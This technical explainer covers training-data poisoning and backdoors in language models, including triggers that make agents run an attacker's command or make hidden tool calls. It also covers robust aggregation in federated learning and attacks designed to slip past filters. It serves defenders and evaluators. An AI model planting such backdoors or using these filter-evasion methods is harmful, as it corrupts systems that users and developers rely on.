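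The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded output.

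The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked with more than 20 times as much clean text.

This changes what a filter has to achieve. Suppose, as an illustration, that an attacker plants 25,000 such documents and a filter removes 99% of them. The remaining 250 are as many as the successful attacks needed. To get down to 100, the filter would have to remove 99.6%. In general, if an attack fails with $k$ or fewer documents and the attacker plants $N$, the filter needs a detection rate of at least

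$$1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

The attacker can raise this requirement by planting more.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is well below the size of the largest current models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

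Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. But in the 1,000-example dataset, the number required rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate 16-fold. "Near-constant" therefore means constant as the dataset grows, and 250 is not a universal threshold.

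### What later studies add

The 2026 studies generally support the importance of the count, but their thresholds differ widely.

| Study | Training | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 100 failed; 250 succeeded |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 gave over 80% success |
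| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Hidden tool call | None succeeded below 750; success common from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion parameters | Run the attacker's command | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of prompts; about 500,000 on 20% |

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Clean data helped hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

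Clean data can even make an attack work. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make a model answer in German when a prompt mentions the name Michael. As the number of clean examples increased to 100,000, the share of German answers rose from 0% to 72%. Testing a model trained only on the poison could therefore miss a working attack.

A much more dangerous behaviour needed more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to work as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent type a command to download and run a script from the attacker's website. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced this command.

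When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a rare trigger string worked on 20% of prompts in one training run of the largest model, and on an average of 10.5% over three runs. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4%. These figures suggest that a filter that removed 99.5% of the poison at random would have sharply weakened the backdoor without eliminating it. But the low-dose results come from single runs, and the trigger worked on only 0.8% of prompts at 0.01%, a dose 20 times higher. All the models also trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

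The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to favour one company over another. After clean instruction training, their 65-million-parameter model retained about 40% of the effect, while their 709-million-parameter model retained under 15%.

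Graf and colleagues also estimated how much poison survives ordinary data processing if an attacker posts it in website comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled from a public crawl. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

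About 99.87% of attempts therefore fail, which would look excellent as a detection rate. But an attacker who wants 250 pages in the dataset needs about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. Most of the failed attempts fail because the page has nowhere to comment. An attacker who skips those pages would need about 6,300 comments, if the crawler visits every page that carries one.

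That estimate uses the 250-document threshold from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poisoned text and may not be enough.

Share still matters for damage to general performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise in a model's perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, as they increased the poisoned share of the training tokens, $\varepsilon$. A power law fitted their results:

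$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Under this law, a filter that removes 99% of the poison at random reduces the damage to $0.01^a$ of its original level. For example, this is a hundredth if $a = 1$ and a tenth if $a = 0.5$. Halder and colleagues found that the exponent changed with model size and training time, so an operator can't apply one model's exponent to another.

### Most flagged clients may be honest

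A detector's false alarms also affect the model. As an illustration, take 10,000 clients, of whom 1% are malicious, with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 malicious clients and 495 honest ones, so its precision is only 16%. In general, for a malicious share $p$ and a false positive rate $FPR$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot DR}{p \cdot DR + (1-p)\,FPR}$$

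The filter is still useful for a single round because it lowers the malicious share among accepted clients from 1% to about 0.05%. If the wrongly flagged clients are a random 5% of the honest ones, leaving them out increases the random error of the honest average by only about 2.6%.

Permanent bans exclude far more honest clients. If the detector decides independently in each round and the server bans clients at their first flag, it will ban half of the honest clients that take part in every round within 14 rounds, and more than 99% within 100. Waiting for a second flag raises precision from 16% to 78%, but only if errors in different rounds are independent. If the detector flags the same unusual honest clients every time, precision stays at about 15%.

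Such persistent errors are likely because filters like the one Aljumaily and colleagues tested reject atypical sites most often. The model then loses those sites' unusual data. Removing honest clients also gives any missed attacker more weight. In the earlier example with 80 honest clients, wrongly excluding half of them would raise the weight of one missed attacker's update from 1/81 to 1/41.

### Removing only part of the poison

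Developers sometimes discover poison after training. They can retrain without the examples they have identified, but the ones they missed stay in the dataset. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) coined the term "corrective unlearning" for undoing the harm when only some of the poison is known.

In one test on image classifiers, researchers created a backdoor by putting a small white patch on 1% of the training images (500 images) and labelling them all as the same class. They then retrained the model from scratch without the poisoned images that the developer was assumed to have identified, and measured its accuracy on test images with the patch. Retraining did not improve accuracy when the developer had identified less than 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, or 0.2% of the dataset.

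When Goel and colleagues introduced ordinary labelling errors by swapping labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, retraining helped more as the developer identified more of the wrong labels. The backdoor, however, stayed in place until most of the poison was removed.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the identified poison than for the rest of the data. This works if a few parameters carry the backdoor, as Goel and colleagues observed they did. The method lowered accuracy on images without the patch by 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on another. It did nothing to undo the effect of the swapped labels, which was spread over many parameters.

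These tests are easier for the developer than a real attack would be. Goel and colleagues assume that the identified poison is a random sample of all the poison, as it would be if the developer carefully inspected a random part of the dataset. But a filter catches the most conspicuous examples, which may reveal little about the rest. An attacker could plant obvious poison with one trigger and hide a second backdoor elsewhere. The tests also leave out clean examples wrongly identified as poison, which would be common when poison is rare. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also says that retraining on the remaining data is not the gold standard in this setting, and that the task becomes harder as the identified fraction falls.

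Further training on clean data doesn't require a list of poisoned examples, but it has had mixed results. Souly and colleagues reduced the success rate of their German backdoor to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo with about 100 extra examples, and to almost zero in a smaller model with more examples. These were German questions with English answers, chosen to counter a behaviour the team already knew about. Hu and colleagues used a standard clean training sequence that did not target their backdoor. When the trigger was file paths containing a company's name, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

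## Checking what a robust aggregation rule guarantees

Unlike a measured detection rate, the theory of robust aggregation provides a limit on the attackers' influence that holds for every update they could send, including updates from attacks that nobody has invented yet. An operator relying on this limit needs to know which quantity it bounds and what it assumes.

### The definition

The standard form of the guarantee comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let $F$ be an aggregation rule that turns the updates $g_1, \dots, g_n$ of $n$ clients into one vector, and let $f$ be the largest number of malicious clients that the server allows for, with $f < n/2$. The rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every possible list of updates and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

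$$\lVert F(g_1, \dots, g_n) - \bar g_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert g_i - \bar g_S \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar g_S$ is the plain mean of the updates in $S$. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and $\bar g_S$. On the right, $\kappa$ multiplies the spread of $S$, which is the average squared distance of its updates from $\bar g_S$. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ depends on the rule, $n$ and $f$, but not on the updates, and a smaller $\kappa$ gives a stronger guarantee.

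The inequality must hold for every set of $n-f$ clients because the server does not know which are honest. One of those sets contains only honest clients, and for that set the inequality limits how far the attackers can move the output from the honest mean.

In the earlier example with five clients, the honest updates were 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the malicious one was −9. The honest mean is 1.0 and the honest spread is 0.035. Krum's output of 1.1 has a squared error of 0.01, or 0.29 times the spread. The trimmed mean's output of 0.93 has a squared error of 0.13 times the spread. For the plain mean the ratio is 114, and the attacker can raise it without limit by sending a more extreme number, so no finite $\kappa$ covers it. For Krum and the trimmed mean, $\kappa$ may have to be larger than the ratios in this example, because it must cover the worst possible list of updates.

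### The limit that no rule can beat

Allouah and colleagues prove that every robust rule has

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With 10 clients and $f = 3$, this is 3/4, or 0.75. With 100 clients and $f = 20$, it is 20/60, or 0.33. The limit grows without bound as the malicious share approaches one half.

An example with ten clients, seven of them honest, shows how the proof works. Suppose seven clients send 0 and three send 1. If the honest clients are the seven that sent 0, their spread is zero and the rule must output exactly 0. But the honest clients could also be the three that sent 1 and four of the others. Their mean is then 3/7, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 9/49. Their spread is 12/49, so $\kappa$ must be at least 9/12. No rule can do better, because the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases.

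The table compares this limit with the values of $\kappa$ that Allouah and colleagues prove for three common rules, where $r = f/(n-2f)$. Their version of Krum uses one more neighbour in each score than the original.

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | $n=10$, $f=3$ | $n=100$, $f=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | $r$ | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | $6r(1+r)$ | 7.88 | 2.67 |
| Krum | $6(1+r)$ | 10.50 | 8.00 |
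| Coordinate-wise median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 12.25 | 7.11 |

Since the definition uses squared distances, a $\kappa$ of 10.5 means that Krum's output stays within about 3.2 typical honest deviations of the honest mean, whatever three attackers out of ten send. This guarantee is loose, but a rule may do better than its entry in the table because the proofs may overstate $\kappa$.

As attackers become rarer, $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero for the trimmed mean but not for Krum or the median. Suppose 100 honest clients split evenly between −1 and +1, and a single attacker sends +1. The honest mean is 0, but Krum and the median both output 1 because 51 of the 101 values are +1. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and outputs about 0.01.

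### What the guarantee leaves open

The limit becomes looser as honest clients' data differ more. If the honest updates lie ten times as far from their mean, the permitted error is ten times as large, even if the attackers control no additional clients.

Allouah and colleagues also work out what this means for a whole training run. Suppose the spread of the honest clients' gradients never exceeds $G^2$, and every honest client computes its gradient on all of its data. After $T$ rounds with a suitable learning rate, the returned model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

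$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\Delta}{T}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the honest clients' average loss, $\nabla \mathcal{L}_H$ is its gradient, $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The second term vanishes as training continues. If the honest clients have identical data, $G$ is zero, so training approaches a point where the honest loss is flat no matter what the attackers do, a guarantee that no measured detection rate can support.

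If the clients' data differ, the first term remains however long training lasts. Earlier work proved that every learning algorithm has a minimum error proportional to $(f/n)G^2$, so a better rule can lower the first term but never remove it. For the trimmed mean with 10 clients and $f = 3$, the first term is $31.5\,G^2$, which allows a gradient 5.6 times as long as $G$. If the clients are very different, an untrained model's gradient might already be within that limit.

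The guarantee also requires at most $f$ malicious clients per round. In cross-device training, the server draws a new sample of clients each round. Suppose 10% of all clients are malicious and the server samples ten at random with $f = 3$. About 13 in every 1,000 rounds will include more than three malicious clients, and the guarantee does not apply in those rounds. With samples of 100 and $f = 20$, more than $f$ malicious clients appear in fewer than one round in 1,000. The larger sample makes the assumption safer even though the tolerated share falls from 30% to 20%.

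Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers parameters and gradients, not how many mistakes the model makes. A small change in the parameters can cause a large change in the model's answers. For example, a classifier might compute a score $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$ and choose class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. If $x$ has length 50, a parameter change of length 0.1 in the direction of $x$ moves the score by 5. This can change a score of −2.5 to 2.5, turning a fairly confident B into an equally confident A. Certified prediction methods aim to limit changes in the answers instead.

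An attacker with a narrow goal can exploit this gap. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues used one malicious client out of ten to make a shared model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. All clients drew their data from the same distribution, which should make a malicious update easier to spot. The malicious client trained on the wrong label and multiplied its update by ten to offset the averaging. The model was highly confident in the wrong answer after three rounds of plain averaging, and it still reached good accuracy on validation data.

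Bhagoji and colleagues report that targeted poisoning also succeeded with high confidence against Krum and the coordinate-wise median. This is consistent with the theory, because one attacker among ten is well within what both rules tolerate, and the limit on their error applied throughout. But limiting the distance from the honest mean does not stop a model from learning one wrong answer while it converges on everything else. The attack used an unaltered picture rather than a trigger, but a backdoor can stay within the limit in the same way.

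### Weak and strong aggregators

The permitted error grows with the number of parameters, $d$, even though $d$ does not appear in any of the formulas for $\kappa$. This is because the spread on the right side of the definition adds up the variation in all the parameters. If honest updates vary independently with a variance of 1 in each parameter, their spread is $d$ and the permitted error is $\sqrt{\kappa d}$. For a model with a million parameters and $\kappa = 1$, the output may lie 1,000 units from the honest mean, although honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in any single direction.

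Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, use a measure that makes this growth visible. They compare the error with $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction in which they vary most. With $\varepsilon = f/n$ for the malicious share, and leaving out constants, the worst-case errors are

$$\text{weak aggregators: } \sqrt{\varepsilon d}\;\sigma \qquad\qquad \text{strong aggregators: } \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\sigma$$

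The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all weak in this sense. The median and the trimmed mean aggregate each parameter separately, so attackers can shift every parameter by a modest amount that looks normal on its own. The squares of these errors add up, so $d$ equal errors produce a total error $\sqrt d$ times as large as each one.

A strong aggregator searches all directions, including those that combine many parameters, for the one in which the updates vary most. Small, consistent shifts in many parameters appear as one large shift along a diagonal. If the variance in the direction it finds exceeds a threshold, the aggregator removes or downweights the updates farthest out in that direction and searches again. Once no direction has excessive variance, the remaining malicious updates can shift the mean only by an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$, regardless of the model's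 size.

The difficulty is computing time, because finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes time proportional to $d^3$ for a model with $d$ parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, and even their small image classifiers had 320,000 or more. Practical versions therefore cut each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

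HIDRA, the attack that Choudhary and colleagues designed, exploits the chunks. In each chunk, all malicious clients send the same vector, shifted from the honest mean towards zero and beyond, as far as the threshold allows, to cancel the honest updates so that the model learns nothing. The filters they tested had a threshold of about 4.5 times the estimated honest variance. With 20% malicious clients, the attack formula places the malicious vectors about 4.5 standard deviations from the honest mean, which moves the average in that chunk by about 0.9 standard deviations. Over the 320 chunks of the smaller model, the errors combine to $0.9 \times \sqrt{320}$, or about 16 standard deviations. The total grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, as it does for a weak aggregator.

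In tests with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, HIDRA lowered accuracy from 94% to 7% on handwritten digits and by 62 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The filter removed none of the malicious updates, although in trial runs it had removed all of those from an older attack designed against the trimmed mean. When the attackers could see only their own clients' honest updates, accuracy still fell by 86 points on the digits, but by only 26 on the photographs.

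The theorem about strong aggregators covers a filter that examines whole updates, but the software applied that filter to pieces of them, so HIDRA did not disprove the theorem. An operator should therefore check that the code runs the rule the proof describes. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that HIDRA is not stealthy and that a specialised check could recognise it.

### A practical strong aggregator

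Choudhary and colleagues argue that the heavy computation is fundamental, because for some inputs a fast strong aggregator would provide a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. However, they cite approximate methods whose running time grows with $n^2 d$, which is only linear in the number of parameters. Two of the three researchers later helped build a faster aggregator, RandEigen, which Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*.

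RandEigen first projects the updates at random onto a much smaller number of dimensions, proportional to $\log d$, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. It then estimates the direction of greatest variance in this smaller space and removes updates at random, with a higher probability for those farther out. It repeats this until the greatest variance stops changing, it has removed a set share of the updates, or it reaches a maximum number of passes. It doesn't use chunks or a fixed variance threshold, the two features that HIDRA exploits.

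The proof assumes that fewer than one in 12 updates are malicious. It also assumes that the honest updates are stable, meaning that leaving out a sizeable share of them hardly changes their mean. That share is five times the malicious one, so it can reach 42%, and clients with very different data may not meet this condition. The resulting limit on the error holds on average over the algorithm's random choices, not in every round:

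$$\text{expected error} \le \sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon} + 2\right)\sigma$$

At $\varepsilon = 1/12$, the limit is about $116\,\sigma$, regardless of $d$. HIDRA ruined the digit classifier with an error of about $16\,\sigma$, assuming the filter's estimate of the honest variance was accurate. A limit of $116\,\sigma$ would therefore not rule out such damage in a model of that size. The formula also gives a higher limit when there are fewer attackers, about $903\,\sigma$ at 1%, presumably as a by-product of the proof.

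RandEigen's measured results are much better than the limit. With 20% malicious clients, more than the proof allows, the digit classifier kept 93.4% accuracy under HIDRA, compared with 9.8% for the older filter. For a language model trained to judge sentence sentiment, the accuracies were 92.7% and 43.7%. RandEigen also reduced a backdoor's success rate in that model from 100% to 6.6%. Its protection failed when more than about a third of the clients were malicious.

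These results do not show how RandEigen would fare against an attack designed for it. HIDRA was the only adaptive attack in the main federated tests, and it targets thresholds that RandEigen doesn't have. Lee and colleagues also exclude attacks that reach their goal without moving the average much in any one round, leaving them to future work.

RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per round on the digit classifier, compared with 38 seconds for the older filter and under 0.01 seconds for plain averaging. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points in any test.

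### What strict rules discard

The proof of the lower limit on $\kappa$ also shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. With seven clients at 0 and three at 1, any robust rule with $f = 3$ must output exactly 0. Suppose all ten clients are honest, and the three at 1 are hospitals that treat a disease the other seven never see. The mean of all ten is 0.3, but the rule still outputs 0, discarding the three hospitals' contributions.

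A trimmed mean that drops fewer values keeps more of an honest minority's signal, but it also gives attackers more influence. Suppose seven of ten clients send 0 and three honest clients send 1. Dropping one value at each end gives an average of 0.25, while dropping three gives 0. If the three clients are instead malicious and send 1,000, dropping one value at each end gives 250, while dropping three still gives 0. The operator cannot determine the right setting from the updates, so they have to choose $f$, the number of values dropped at each end, from outside knowledge of how many clients an attacker could control.

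Setting a threshold for a strong aggregator involves the same choice. If honest updates follow a normal distribution in some direction, about 27% lie between one and two standard deviations from the mean, so a filter that cuts in that range removes a large share of honest clients. Choudhary and colleagues note that earlier work therefore recommends thresholds between about 4.5 and 9 times the honest variance. HIDRA places its updates within the extra variance that these thresholds allow.

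### Bringing honest updates closer together

Because the permitted error scales with the honest spread, a server can strengthen the guarantee by reducing that spread before it applies the rule. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust rules, includes bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing and two forms of clipping for this purpose.

In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group and passes the averages to the robust rule. Averages of several honest updates tend to lie closer together than the updates themselves, but one malicious update can corrupt its whole group's average. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of two, an attacker may control up to 20 of the 50 averages, which raises the malicious share from 20% to 40%. To keep that share below half in the worst case, $s$ must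 stay below roughly $n/(2f)$. With 10 clients and $f = 3$, this rules out even groups of two. Allouah and colleagues also point out that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the random shuffles, so attackers can do more damage in unlucky rounds.

Nearest-neighbour mixing is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the example with five clients, each honest update is averaged with the other three honest ones, so all four become exactly 1.0. The malicious −9 becomes −1.55, the average of itself and its three nearest neighbours. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all output 1.0. The amount of computation grows with $n^2 d$, about the same as for Krum.

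Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

For Krum with 100 clients and $f = 5$, mixing lowers the proven coefficient from 6.3 to 3.1. At $f = 20$, it raises the coefficient from 8 to 18, which is a weaker guarantee. The proof therefore supports mixing mainly when there are few attackers.

Their experiments show a benefit at higher shares too. They trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and gave the honest clients very different data. The table shows accuracy under the most harmful of five attacks and includes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

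| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

The trimmed mean has the best proven coefficient of the four rules. But used on its own, it fell to 27.5% accuracy under sign flipping, a crude attack in which malicious clients reverse the direction of the update, while the geometric median stayed at 57.9%. The ranking by proven coefficient is therefore a poor guide to which rule will keep a particular model accurate. Bucketing helped the other three rules but hurt the geometric median.

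The comparison comes from the team that proposed mixing. It also uses the highest accuracy each model reached during training, so the final models may have been worse. Even the best combination lost 19 points, and a sixth attack could lower its accuracy further. The proven coefficient also covers that attack, but an operator cannot use it to work out how much accuracy would be left.

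## Designing an attack against a known filter

An evaluator has to attack a defended model to find out how much accuracy it will keep. The measurement is informative only if the evaluator builds the attack for that defence, which starts with deciding what the attacker knows, controls and wants.

### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) sorts attackers by whether they know the server's aggregation rule and whether they can see the honest clients' updates.

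| Knows the rule | Sees honest updates | How the attacker plans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Computes exactly what the server will output |
| Yes | No | Does the same with estimated honest updates |
| No | Yes | Stays close to the honest updates |
| No | No | Stays close to estimated honest updates |

Attackers who can't see the honest updates can estimate them, because the clients they control usually hold ordinary data as well. The attackers train on this data as an honest client would and treat the resulting updates as a sample of the honest ones.

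Few real attackers could see every honest update, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that this level of knowledge has limited practical significance. Operators can still use it in tests to measure the worst case, because they have all of this information about their own servers.

An attacker may also know only part of the rule. One who knows that a filter limits length, but doesn't know the limit, has to leave a margin. Aljumaily and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker the reference update and both limits, so it could use 95% of the permitted length. An evaluator should therefore decide separately whether the attacker knows the type of rule, its thresholds and any reference data.

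The evaluator also decides how many clients the attacker controls, whether the attacker can write updates directly, and whether the attack is untargeted or aims to plant a backdoor.

### Maximum harm, subject to acceptance

Most attacks on a known defence solve some version of the same problem. Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the malicious updates and $g_1, \dots, g_h$ the honest ones. The attacker looks for

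$$\max_{u_1, \dots, u_m} H\big(F(u_1, \dots, u_m, g_1, \dots, g_h)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(u_i) \le t \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $F$ is the aggregation rule, $H$ is the harm to the model, $s$ is the filter's suspicion score and $t$ is its threshold. Krum has no threshold, so the condition is instead that it selects a malicious update. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean don't accept or reject whole updates, so the attacker maximises the harm done by the output with no such condition to meet.

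Attackers usually can't find the exact set of updates that does the most harm while passing the filter, because the harm depends on the trained model and checking each candidate properly would mean training again. They therefore use a substitute for harm, such as the distance between the server's output and the mean of the honest updates in the current round. The filter's scores may also depend on the malicious updates, so which updates it accepts can change as the attacker tries different ones.

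Such a search gives a lower limit on the damage an attack can do. If it finds little damage, either the defence is strong or the search was poor, and the evaluator has to rule out the second explanation.

### Five filters that missed coordinated poison

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives a clear early demonstration in centralised training. It tests attacks against five filters for cleaning a binary classifier's training data. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter then removed the 5% of each class that it scored as most suspicious.

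| Filter | Removes examples that | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Lie far from the centre of their class | Stays within the limit |
| Slab | Lie far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres | Stays within the limit |
| Loss | Fit badly with a model trained on all the data | Forms clusters |
| SVD | Lie outside the few directions that explain most of the data | Forms clusters |
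| k-NN | Lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Forms clusters |

Clustering poisoned examples evades filters that are sensitive to a few examples. Six identical poisoned examples each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the k-NN filter scores all six as perfectly normal, however far they lie from the clean data. The loss filter fails because its model also trains on the poison, and fitting a whole cluster reduces the training loss more than fitting one stray example.

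The two filters based on class centres are harder to evade in this way, because 3% of the data can hardly move a centre. But because the centres are so stable, the attacker can predict which examples the filter will accept. Koh and colleagues searched the region of accepted examples for the most harmful ones, updating the region's limits as the poison changed. Even when they calculated the limits from the clean data and never updated them, the attacks remained effective.

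Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can concentrate poison at just two points, one for each class, without limiting which models the attack can produce. The result holds for two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, when the region the filter accepts is fixed and convex. Any model that an attacker can produce with a set of accepted examples can also be produced this way, without using more examples. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

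"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" describes three attacks. In one, the attacker first chooses a model with a high error on test data but a low error on the training data, then finds examples that pass the filter and make training produce that model. The poisoned examples can have a low loss under the trained model, so a defender cannot rely on finding them by looking for examples the model fits badly.

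Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the test error against all five filters, each tested separately. On the Enron dataset of spam and ordinary emails, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 3% to 24%. The clean dataset had 4,137 emails, so the attacker needed only about 124 poisoned ones. On the IMDB dataset of film reviews, the same percentage raised the error from 12% to 29%.

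None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters. An evaluator who used only those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked well.

Koh and colleagues generously assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The classifiers were linear. The poisoned emails existed only as word counts, which might not correspond to any readable text, so a person checking the data might have noticed them. However, Koh and colleagues did not try to make the filters discard useful clean examples, which a real attacker could do.

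### A small shift in every parameter

A federated server cannot inspect examples, but attackers can hide among honest updates in much the same way. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, start from the observation that earlier defences expected malicious updates to be far from the honest ones. Their attack moves every parameter by a small multiple of the honest clients' own spread. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values at parameter $j$, all malicious clients send

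$$u_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

The attacker wants the largest $z$ at which the malicious value still becomes the median. Take 50 clients, 12 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs 14 honest clients whose values happen to lie beyond the malicious one. There are 38 honest clients, and the other 24 may lie on the near side. In general, with $n$ clients and $m$ attackers,

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m, \qquad \Phi(z) = \frac{n - m - s}{n - m}$$

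where $s$ is the number of honest clients needed and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. In the example, $\Phi(z) = 24/38 = 0.63$, so $z$ is about 0.34.

The preprint of *A Little Is Enough* uses $(n-s)/n$ instead, which gives 0.58. That version treats the malicious clients as if they also followed the honest distribution. At 0.58, only about 11 of the 38 honest clients would lie beyond the malicious value, three fewer than the attacker needs.

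**Why Krum selects the malicious update.** Krum prefers updates with close neighbours, and a small $z$ makes the malicious update a closer neighbour than an honest one. Let $V$ be the sum of $\sigma_j^2$ over all parameters, and suppose the honest clients' updates vary independently. The average squared distances are then

$$\text{honest to honest: } 2V \qquad\qquad \text{malicious to honest: } (1 + z^2)\,V$$

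Two honest updates each deviate randomly from the mean, and both deviations add to the distance between them. The malicious update deviates from the mean only by the fixed shift, so it is closer, on average, to honest updates than they are to each other whenever $z$ is below 1.

With 50 clients and 12 attackers, Krum scores each update by adding up the distances to its 36 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. A malicious update has 11 identical copies at distance zero and 25 honest neighbours at $1.11V$, for a score of about $28V$. An honest update has 12 malicious neighbours at $1.11V$ and 24 honest ones at $2V$, for a score of about $61V$, so Krum picks the malicious update. Because of the copies, this remains true for $z$ up to about 1.4.

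When $z$ is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest mean than a typical honest update is. It still does harm because the attacker pushes every parameter in the same direction each round, so the changes add up, while the errors in honest updates vary in direction from round to round and partly cancel out.

Baruch and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients. About 20% of the clients were malicious and used $z = 1$. Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6%. The paper reports relative drops, which are converted to approximate accuracies below. The Bulyan rule repeatedly applies Krum to select a set of updates, then takes a trimmed mean of that set.

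| Rule | Accuracy under attack | Mitigation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 33% | −10 |
| Bulyan | 29% | −14 |
| Krum | 20% | −23 |

All three robust rules left the model worse off than no defence. Plain averaging reduced the malicious shift to a fifth of its size, while Krum applied it in full. The Krum result closely matches a separate run in which every client applied the shift and accuracy fell to 20.9%.

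A single large update can still ruin a plain average. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who is unsure which aggregation rule the server uses could have one of its clients send such an update and the rest send the small shift.

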